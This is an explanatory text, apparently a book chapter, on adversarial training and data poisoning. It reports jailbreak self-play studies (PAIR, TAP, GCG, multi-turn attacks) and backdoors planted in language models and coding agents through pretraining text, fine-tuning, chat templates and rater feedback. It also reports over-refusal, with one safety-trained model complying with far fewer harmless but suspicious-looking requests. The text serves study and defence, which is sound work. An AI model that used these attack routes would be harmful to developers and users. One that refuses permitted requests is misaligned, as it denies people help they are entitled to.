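In adversarial training, a developer runs a program that alters inputs to make a model give wrong answers, while training the model on the altered inputs. The program is designed to cause errors, as a real attacker would, whereas a GAN's generator is trained to produce realistic samples. But as in a GAN, the developer sets the program's objective, limits how it can alter inputs and decides when it stops.

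### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training pictures as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that an attacker could cause by altering it:

minimize over θ: E[ max over d in S of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

The symbols are the same as in the formula for the attack, and E is the average over labelled pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change, d, that raises the loss the most, and the outer minimum is the developer's search for parameters that keep that loss low.

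The training loop solves both problems approximately. For small colour pictures, it ran as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of labelled pictures.
2. It alters each one by projected gradient descent, the many-step attack, using the model's current parameters. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 from a random starting point and let no pixel change by more than 8/255.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered pictures and their correct labels.
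4. It moves the parameters one step against that gradient, discards the altered pictures and draws the next batch.

This attack starts afresh for every picture, whereas a GAN's generator keeps its parameters from one step to the next. The attack also runs after the program has set the model's parameters for that step, so the simulated attacker acts after the defender, as a real one does.

The third step treats the altered picture as fixed, although a slightly different model would have a different worst change. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained meet neither condition, because their loss is not smooth everywhere and the attack only approximates the maximum. They relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

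An attack with seven steps adds seven gradient calculations to the one that updates the model, so adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 3 to 30 times the usual training time.

Training against a simulated attacker also requires a larger network. The boundary between two classes must avoid every version of each picture that the attacker is allowed to make, so it usually has a more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the many-step attack, the networks gave the same answer for every picture, even though they could have learned to be accurate with ordinary training.

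### Why resistance costs accuracy

For a linear classifier, the worst change is easy to calculate. Let the margin, m, be the classifier's total, with its sign chosen so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−m)), the same as for the spam filter. The worst change moves every input number by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

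worst margin = m − ε · Σ|wᵢ|

Model A in the table below is the earlier classifier with 1,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01. Model B uses only 20 of the 1,000 numbers, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. The attacker may change each number by 0.2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 10 | 2 |
| Margin on the original picture | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Loss on the original picture | 0.31 | 0.37 |
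| Margin after the worst change | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Loss after the worst change | 1.31 | 0.51 |

Of two models, A and B, ordinary training favours A because it has the lower loss on the original picture, while adversarial training favours B because it still gives the right answer after the attack.

Both models classify the original picture correctly, so B's only disadvantage here is a slightly higher loss. But a whole test set would include some pictures that depend on the 980 weak clues B doesn't use, and B would get more of those wrong.

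The developer's choice of ε determines which model adversarial training selects. The two worst margins are equal at ε = 0.025, and below that value even adversarial training selects A. Setting ε higher than real attackers need therefore reduces accuracy without any benefit, while setting it too low may produce a model that fails under attack.

### How well it works on standard tests

Mądry and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Their larger network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

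Later results are easier to compare because *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests published models with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody can fully automate the testing of defences, so RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. It excludes models that behave randomly, give an attacker no useful gradient, or run a search before answering. The last rule would exclude Defense-GAN. RobustBench also accepts outside attacks that do better than AutoAttack, one of which lowered a leading model's score from 75.28% to 73.10%.

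The table shows RobustBench's results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Collection | Model | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | First many-step adversarial training (published 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Leading entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
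| ImageNet | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Early entry (October 2019) | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet | Leading entry (first posted December 2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models in this category in July 2026, none newer than 2024. The top-ranked model still gets more than a quarter of attacked pictures wrong, although its developers added 300 million artificial pictures to the training data.

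The table understates how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. On ImageNet, the leading robust model beats the ordinary one, but the ordinary one is an older and smaller network. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The robust models' ordinary accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons across all four of Bunzel's categories used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. On CIFAR-10, exact matches alone gave a gap of 7.9 points, so the substitutes probably did not inflate the result.

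More data and larger networks have helped considerably. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. It classified 71.0% of attacked ImageNet pictures correctly under AutoAttack with the same 4/255 limit, well above the leading model's score in RobustBench's table.

A stronger attack could lower any of these percentages, so none of them is a guarantee. RobustBench also lists a model from 2020 with a mathematical proof that, for 32.24% of the test pictures, no permitted change can fool it. That model classified only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly.

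### When the simulated attacker is too weak

Adversarial training takes less computation if the simulated attacker uses one step instead of seven. Mądry and colleagues tried this and found that, when the attacker was allowed to make large changes, the network learned to handle one-step attacks but had no resistance to many-step ones. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy under many-step attacks can fall to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises quickly.

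A one-step attack always moves the full permitted distance from the original picture, so the network can learn to classify pictures correctly at that distance while still misclassifying some that are closer. Suppose that along the direction of the attack the loss is 0.4 at the original picture, 2.0 halfway to the limit and 0.1 at the limit. The one-step attack tests only the point at the limit, where the loss is 0.1, so the network appears robust during training. An attack that takes small steps reaches the halfway point, where the loss is 2.0, and fools the network.

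The failure is hard to notice during training because the network gets better at handling the one attack it is training on. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the network's weights that does not show in the training loss. A developer therefore has to test the network regularly with a many-step attack on pictures set aside for this test.

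*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. On this account, the pattern that the one-step attack adds works as a trigger. The developer would then have accidentally trained the network to recognize that pattern and respond to it in a special way, while the network learned little about resisting other changes.

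One-step training can still work if the attack varies enough. In 2020, Eric Wong and colleagues started each one-step attack from a random point near the picture, which prevented the collapse in their experiments. RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 model at 43.21% accuracy under attack, less than a percentage point below the model that Mądry's group trained with seven steps, although Wong's network was smaller. Other developers vary the step size or penalize sharp bends in the loss.

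A developer can also use a weak attack early in training and a stronger one later. Wang and colleagues used one attack step during a long first stage of training and three steps during a short second stage. The resulting ImageNet network classified 52.5% of pictures correctly under a 20-step attack. Using three steps in the first stage as well doubled that stage's computation and gave the same accuracy. With one step in both stages, accuracy under attack was 50.6%.

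### Changes that the training attack left out

A strong simulated attacker still searches only the set S that the developer has chosen, so a model trained against it can be weak against other attacks. Adversarial training favoured model B because B resists small changes to every input number, but B is much weaker than model A against an attacker who may change only one number, by any amount. That attacker has to change a number by 100 to bring A's margin to zero, but by only 8 to do the same to B.

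Real networks usually gain some resistance to other kinds of change, but much less than to the kind they trained on. *OODRobustBench*, which covers 706 robust models and includes six kinds of attack not used in their training, found that resistance carried over poorly. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models under several kinds of limit and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

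A network trained against simulated attacks can still fail when an attacker makes larger changes of the same kind. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels had each been changed by up to 0.3. The network stayed accurate against smaller changes, but its accuracy fell sharply soon after the changes exceeded 0.3.

Adversarially trained models can also do poorly on some accidental changes to images. Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to CIFAR-10 pictures and compared an ordinary model with three adversarially trained ones. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of the pictures correctly, while the others classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unusually bad case, since adversarial training helps on average across all the blurs, noise and weather effects in the same test.

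*OODRobustBench* found that models that better resist the attack they trained on also tend to better resist others. The large network that Wang and colleagues trained fits this pattern. They trained it only with a limit on the change to each pixel, then tested it with two limits on the total change, which allow an attacker to concentrate the change on a few pixels. It beat the previous best models trained in the same way by about 14 and 13 percentage points. Even so, *OODRobustBench* concludes that existing methods are unlikely to give high resistance to unforeseen attacks, so improving resistance to the attack used in training will probably not be enough.

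### Opponents that look for information

Developers also train models against opponents that try to recover information from the model instead of making it fail. In 2014 Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky used one to help a classifier work on pictures from two sources, or domains, such as a shop's product photographs and webcam snapshots, when only the pictures from one source had labels. The first part of their network turns each picture into a list of features, and a second network learns to identify the picture's source from those features. The training program reverses the sign of the second network's gradient before passing it back to the first part, which therefore learns features that hide the source. A classifier that learns from those features is more likely to work on both sources.

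Other developers use the same arrangement for privacy, with an opponent trained to recover an attribute such as a writer's age or sex. The opponent's failure does not prove that the information is gone. In 2018 Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained a text model until the opponent could only guess. They then trained a new classifier on the model's features, and it recovered the attribute more often than chance. Like the new classifier, a real attacker would work on a finished model, and could study it for as long as they liked.

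### Language models trained to attack and defend

An attacker may reword a request so that a language model gives a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse to give. Text has no natural equivalent of a limit on each pixel in images, so developers use another model to judge whether the new wording keeps the original intention. They have usually collected successful attacks, trained the model on them, and then repeated the process. Two studies presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning instead train an attacker and a defender at the same time.

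*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model receives a plain request, either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. As the defender, it sees only the rewritten request and answers it. A judging model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The attacker earns points when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender loses the same number. The harmless requests are needed because the defender could otherwise win by refusing everything.

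Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the basic game, the defender's answer to any request is safe, meaning only that the judging model gives it a score of at least zero. The proof assumes that a refusal scores zero, so a defender whose answer scored below zero could always do better by refusing. The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

In the experiments, joint training made the models safer, but many attacks still worked. A 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of the disguised harmful requests in one collection before joint training and 37.2% after. Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks lowered the share only to 50.5%. The jointly trained model still complied with 96.9% of disguised harmless requests, down from 99.2%.

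Training the attacker and defender together also produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks relied on a single tactic. When both learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The reliance on one tactic resembles mode collapse in a GAN whose discriminator is frozen.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train the attacker and defender as separate models, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks cannot also be a safe defender. They also reject a zero-sum game, because an attacker that earned whatever the defender lost could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker wins when the defender helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. A judge compares two answers and picks the better one instead of scoring each. Scoring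 answers separately made the defender less safe and less useful, probably because the models learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Paulus and colleagues also tried preventing the attacker from improving. The defender kept its general abilities but became less safe, which suggests that a simulated attacker has to adapt to remain useful. Developers can also use the trained attacker to test other models.

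They tested how far the protection extends by attacking the trained defenders with three methods from outside the training game. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly based on the target's answers. GCG uses gradients to search for text that has the desired effect, and the text it finds is usually unreadable. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded against versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. The last row shows results for the attacker that Paulus and colleagues trained, which had ten attempts at each request.

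| Attack | Original model | One model in both roles | Two separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Trained attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

Separate models gave much better protection against readable attacks, but not against the unreadable text that GCG produces. A penalty during training had kept the attacker's text close to ordinary language, so the defender trained on little or no unreadable text. Paulus and colleagues chose this limit deliberately and suggest that a separate filter could catch improbable-looking text. Attackers could then try to adapt to the filter too.

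Some of the improvement may come from the models refusing harmless requests. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in the same study complied with 98.8% of harmless requests that were written to look suspicious. After training, it complied with 69.9%. Its compliance on a second test of harmless requests rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so the problem seems to concern the suspicious-looking ones. The Qwen model's compliance on the first test fell less, from 100% to 94.4%.

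Attacks that unfold over several messages were harder still to stop. Liu and colleagues tested their defenders with X-Teaming, in which one model plans a conversation and another carries it out. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% against a 3-billion-parameter model, from 88% to 80% against a 7-billion-parameter model and from 76% to 66% against a 14-billion-parameter model. PAIR's success rate against the same models fell by between 39% and 51% of its original value. The training game consisted of one request and one answer, so the simulated attacker could not spread an attack over a conversation.

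## Where an attacker can enter during training

Training on simulated attacks can make a model more robust, but a real attacker who can add or alter training examples can do lasting damage, because the effects of those examples remain in the model's parameters. Unlike evasion, this kind of attack, called poisoning, can make a model fail on inputs that the attacker never touches.

In the attacker-defender game from 2011, poisoning is a single move. A real pipeline gives an attacker several openings.

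| Step | What the attacker must control | What changes in the model | When the harm shows | Which check can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Pages, pictures or messages that the developer will collect | What it learns from the false examples | In use, sometimes only when a trigger appears | File hashes, delayed collection, filters |
| Labelling | A labeller's account, or material that misleads an honest labeller | The answers it links to certain inputs | In testing, if enough labels are wrong | Second labellers, items with known answers |
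| Reusing models and code | A published model, a file that comes with it, or a software package | Its parameters, or nothing if the harm is in the surrounding code | When a trigger appears, or as soon as the code runs | Signatures, inspection of files and parameters |
| Training shared among participants | One participant's device | The shared parameters, directly | After the next round, or when a trigger appears | Limits on the size of each update |
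| Fine-tuning | Examples or ratings of answers | Specific behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests | Usually when a trigger appears | Checks on contributors, tests with suspected triggers |
| Retraining | Part of what the model sees in everyday use | What it treats as normal | Gradually, over several rounds | Comparison with an older, trusted model |

### What 100 messages can do to a spam filter

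Suppose a developer trains a filter on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "tender" appears in 10 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. A simple estimate of how strongly a word signals spam is:

score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

The word "tender" starts with a score of 0. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages containing it, which make up about 1% of the enlarged training set. The word now appears in 100 of 5,100 spam messages (1.96%) and still in 0.2% of legitimate mail, so its score rises to 0.0196/0.0216, or about 0.91.

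The scores of common words are much harder to shift. If "meeting" appears in 2,500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, the same attack raises its score only from 0.17 to 0.19.

Huang and colleagues used this weakness against SpamBayes. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate message, but most messages contain several rare words. In their dictionary attack, each attack message contains an enormous list of words, and training on it raises the scores of all of them. They started with 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tried lists from a spelling dictionary and lists of 25,000 or 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups. The attack messages made up at most 10% of the training set, and a small percentage was enough to make the filter unusable. If the list resembles the victim's real mail, the attacker can send shorter messages with nearly the same effect.

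Their focused attack tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words that the message will contain and sends spam full of them. In the experiment, the filter had learned from 5,000 messages, again half spam, and the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word of the target. Averaged over 200 targets, this attack was also highly effective when the attacker supplied a small share of the training data.

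### General damage, chosen targets and backdoors

The dictionary attack lowers a filter's general accuracy, so a developer who tests the filter on ordinary mail will notice it. The size of such damage depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text when a fraction ε of their training text was corrupted. The damage roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ. If the training loss were smooth and training reached its minimum, a would normally be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with the model's size and the length of training. In each case, adding clean data reduces the damage by lowering ε.

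The focused attack is harder to notice because the target message probably isn't in the test set. A backdoor is even harder to notice, because the attacker decides when the model will fail. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg described the best-known early example, BadNets. They imagined a company that pays an outsider to train its network. The outsider adds copies of some training pictures, each with a small mark and the wrong label. One of their networks recognized road signs normally, but mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign. The network passed its tests because the usual test pictures had no sticker.

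Stickers also fooled the classifier in Eykholt and Evtimov's stop sign experiment, but that model had been trained normally, so a program had to work out a pattern that would fool it. An attacker who plants a backdoor can pick almost any sticker and train the network to respond to it.

BadNets relied on wrong labels, which a careful person could find by looking through the training pictures. Some poisoning leaves every label correct. The attacks on SpamBayes are a simple case, since a user who marks a junk message full of dictionary words as spam is right. In 2018 Ali Shafahi and colleagues found a way to do the same with pictures. Suppose an attacker wants a network to mistake one particular photograph of an airplane, t, for a frog. The attacker takes a picture of a frog, b, and looks for an altered picture, p, that minimizes

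||f(p) − f(t)||² + β ||p − b||²

f(p) is the list of features that the network computes from p. The first term makes p resemble the airplane in those features, and the second keeps p looking like the original frog to a person. The weight β sets the balance between them. A labeller correctly labels p as a frog. For the network to classify p correctly, training has to move the decision boundary so that this region of features counts as "frog", and the network then classifies the airplane as a frog too. One such picture could be enough when the developer retrained only the last layer of an existing network. When the developer trained the whole network, the features changed too, and the attack needed about 50 pictures.

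### Collecting data from the web

These attacks assume that the attacker can get examples into the training set. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, partly because of storage costs and copyright, so each developer downloads the pictures separately. When the owner of a web domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the listed addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, by buying $60 worth of expired domains.

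The attacker can't change the captions but can choose domains whose pictures already have useful ones. Carlini and colleagues simulated this attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in the intended way in 60% of cases. They also bought expired domains and recorded the requests that arrived, without serving any pictures. The requests showed that they could have poisoned over 800 downloads of the ten datasets. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning and found none.

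Their second attack needs only a few minutes' control of a page. Many developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which at the time copied English articles in a fixed order starting on the 1st and 20th of each month. Carlini's group could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied. An attacker could therefore edit the article just beforehand, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a moderator removed it soon after. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits to test this, and the estimate ignores limits on how fast one person can edit, so a real attacker would probably poison fewer.

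Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that requires no purchase, which is posting comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches a language model's training data as a product of three figures:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first is the share of web pages with comments, the second the share of comments that survive plain-text extraction, and the third the share of the resulting documents that pass the developer's filters. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which around 6,500 would have comments. The estimate somewhat overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that anyone can post on every page with comments, although some sites require an account.

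Some people are trying to poison models. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, created in January, that discusses ways of feeding false information to AI systems. Misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. However, a search summary can copy a claim from a page it has just retrieved, so this incident is not evidence that anyone changed a trained model.

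### How many documents a large model needs

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The study challenged the view that larger language models are safer because their developers train them on more text. That view followed from describing attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls, as researchers used to do. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter for the main comparison.

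Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write normally unless the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

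The spam filter's word score is a rough analogy for why the amount of clean data might matter so little, though language models are far more complicated than word counts. With ten times as much clean mail, the score of "tender" under attack would be 0.50 instead of 0.91, because legitimate messages keep using the word while the 100 attack messages become a smaller share of the spam. But if the attacker uses a made-up word that nobody else writes, its score is 1 whether the filter has processed ten thousand clean messages or ten million, because no clean message contains it. If the filter gives less weight to rare words, as SpamBayes does, the attacker needs a minimum number of messages, but that minimum does not depend on the amount of clean mail.

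The result has important limits. Gibberish is fairly harmless and probably easy to teach, and the largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

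In an October 2026 follow-up, a team that included some of the same researchers tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and another was a string of rare characters.

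When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare characters. For the 0.6-billion-parameter agent, the rates were 13.1% and 2.1%. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the larger agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare characters. That figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not report results for the file path at that poisoning level.

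Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the 2025 study did. So a similar amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study but hardly ever produced a harmful command in the later one. This doesn't refute the near-constant number, because all three of the later models trained on the same amount of text. But 250 is not a general threshold. The number an attacker needs depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows.

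The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu's group found that larger agents were more vulnerable. Graf's group taught models to prefer one company to another, such as Boeing to Airbus, and found that clean instruction training removed more of the bias from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a specific trigger because ordinary training examples are more likely to contradict it.

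### Labelling

Spam filters and most image classifiers need labeled training data, and an attacker may be able to influence the people who label it. Language models learn from raw text by predicting the next token, so nobody has to label that text.

Huang and colleagues thought people were unlikely to mislabel their own mail deliberately and hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate. It is easier to trick them into marking a strange but harmless message as spam, so both attacks on SpamBayes are designed to block legitimate mail rather than let spam through. A large webmail service is more exposed, because spammers can open accounts and label their own messages as legitimate. The service can mix in messages whose correct labels it already knows and give less weight to accounts that mislabel them. But a patient spammer could label those messages correctly and mislabel only the spam they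 want delivered.

### Reusing models and code

Most developers who use a large model download one that somebody else has trained, along with the files and code needed to run it. An attacker who publishes or alters any of these doesn't need access to the developer's training data.

Microsoft researchers published two warnings in November 2026 about attackers tampering with models and training data. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. The agent executes the attacker's command when a specific trigger appears. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published two days after the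 first warning, says that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Developers who fine-tune a downloaded model on a downloaded dataset are exposed to both kinds of poisoning.

A model can be unsafe even if its parameters are clean. Language models usually come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the model's input format. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a poisoned template for CodeScout-14B, a model that writes software. When the developer typed "make it production ready", the template secretly added an instruction to load a script from the attacker's website into the finished application. The script stole a token that gave access to the developer's programming environment. In five trials without the phrase, the generated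 files contained nothing suspicious. Because the backdoor is in the template, a search for strange parameters would not find it, though a person reading the template might.

Attackers can also enter through ordinary software packages, as criminals already do. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained code that ran when Python started and stole login credentials for cloud services. No model learned anything from this, so it was not poisoning in the sense used here, but anyone who steals a developer's credentials may be able to change their data or models.

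### Training shared among participants

Hitaj and colleagues found that one participant in federated learning could reconstruct what another's data looked like. A participant can also poison the shared model, because the server normally averages the changes that everyone sends. Suppose 99 honest participants each send a change of +0.01 to a certain weight, and one attacker sends −50. The average is about −0.49, so the weight falls even though everyone else's changes would have raised it. In 2018 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues used exaggerated updates of this kind to install a backdoor in a single round.

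The server can use the median instead, which is still 0.01 here, or cap the size of each change. With a cap of 0.05, the average would be 0.0094 and the attack would have almost no effect. An attacker who knows the cap can stay below it and spread the attack over many rounds. These defenses are also harder to apply in systems that protect privacy by hiding each participant's update from the server and revealing only the total.

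### Fine-tuning on examples and human feedback

Developers use much less data for fine-tuning than for the first stage of training, but Souly and colleagues found that the attacker's share of the fine-tuning data still mattered little. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. When they kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the backdoor changed little.

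*SilentCall* (2026) confirms that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data for agents that use software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it failed with 750 even when they made up 49% of the data. From about 1,000 examples it often took hold. Near the threshold, success depended on the random starting conditions of the run. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier attack on instruction training succeeded with 100 poisoned examples, several times fewer than in these runs.

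Clean examples can help the attacker, because a model trained mostly on poisoned examples may misbehave without the trigger, and the developer will notice. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training on the poisoned digits alone taught the network to answer "7" when it saw the trigger, but it also learned to associate the same kind of digit with 7 when the trigger was absent. Adding correctly labelled digits removed that association but kept the response to the trigger. The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned digits, however many clean ones were added.

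Human feedback gives an attacker another way in. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr described how a dishonest rater could exploit this process by writing harmful requests that contain a secret word and always preferring the harmful answer. The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly when the word is present, so the language model learns to produce them. Comparing raters' choices would catch a careless attacker, but only if a second rater sees the same requests.

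### Retraining

To study attacks on retraining, Huang and colleagues used a detector that monitored the 54 links of Abilene, a US research network, for unusual traffic. The detector learned the main patterns in how traffic on the links rose and fell, and raised an alarm when traffic departed from them. It learned from unlabeled traffic that was assumed to be harmless.

The attacker wanted to flood one route later without setting off the alarm. While the detector was learning, the attacker sent extra traffic, called chaff, along that route. The chaff made traffic on the route more variable, so the detector came to treat large surges there as normal. An attacker who could see traffic only where the chaff entered the network increased the share of floods that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28% by raising average traffic on the links by 10%.

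Chaff on that scale might attract attention if it appeared all at once. In a second experiment, the attacker started with a little and increased it by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Chaff doubles in 70 weeks at the slowest of these rates and in five at the fastest. The detector retrained each week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything it had flagged. At growth rates of 5% and 15%, it missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. The slower schedules were harder to notice but took many weeks to do the same damage.

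The weekly cleaning failed because the detector used for it had been trained on earlier chaff. A developer could instead compare each new detector with one trained on traffic from a trusted period. But legitimate traffic changes too, so the developer would have to decide which changes to accept.

### How well the checks work

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the publisher of an image dataset lists a hash for every picture, a developer can reject any picture that somebody has replaced. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six datasets to publish hashes. However, when the researchers checked a dataset of 3.3 million pictures collected in 2018, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, but website owners often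 resize or recompress pictures for innocent reasons. A developer who used the hashes to reject every replaced picture would therefore have lost 62% of the pictures still available.

Hashes also can't help if the original was bad. The malicious releases of Microsoft's package appeared under its real name, so their hashes would have matched the ones listed beside them. General web pages have no trusted original to compare with.

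Waiting works better for Wikipedia. When editors undo an edit, they do so within five minutes about half the time and within a day about 90% of the time. Holding each article for a day and then applying corrections from trusted moderators would therefore cut vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth of its current level. Attackers could still choose articles or languages that few moderators watch.

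Filters for poor-quality text did little against the poisoned comments that Graf's group tested. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments and 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, so they were mostly rejecting pages for reasons other than the poison. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived.

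A filter that looks for one kind of poison can miss another. Hu's group tried documents that imitated a conversation in which an agent obeyed the trigger, and documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. A developer could search for the conversation format, but the prose documents have no comparable marker. In the largest agent with the file path trigger, the prose documents had a success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. Because attackers may need few documents, a filter also has to catch nearly all of them. If an attacker plants 2,500 of the gibberish documents and the filter removes 90%, 250 remain, which was enough in the 2025 study.

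Another option is to train a model with and without a batch of new data and compare the two on trusted examples. This should catch the dictionary attack, which damages the filter's performance on most mail. It would probably miss the focused attack, because the targeted message has not arrived yet and so is not among the trusted examples.

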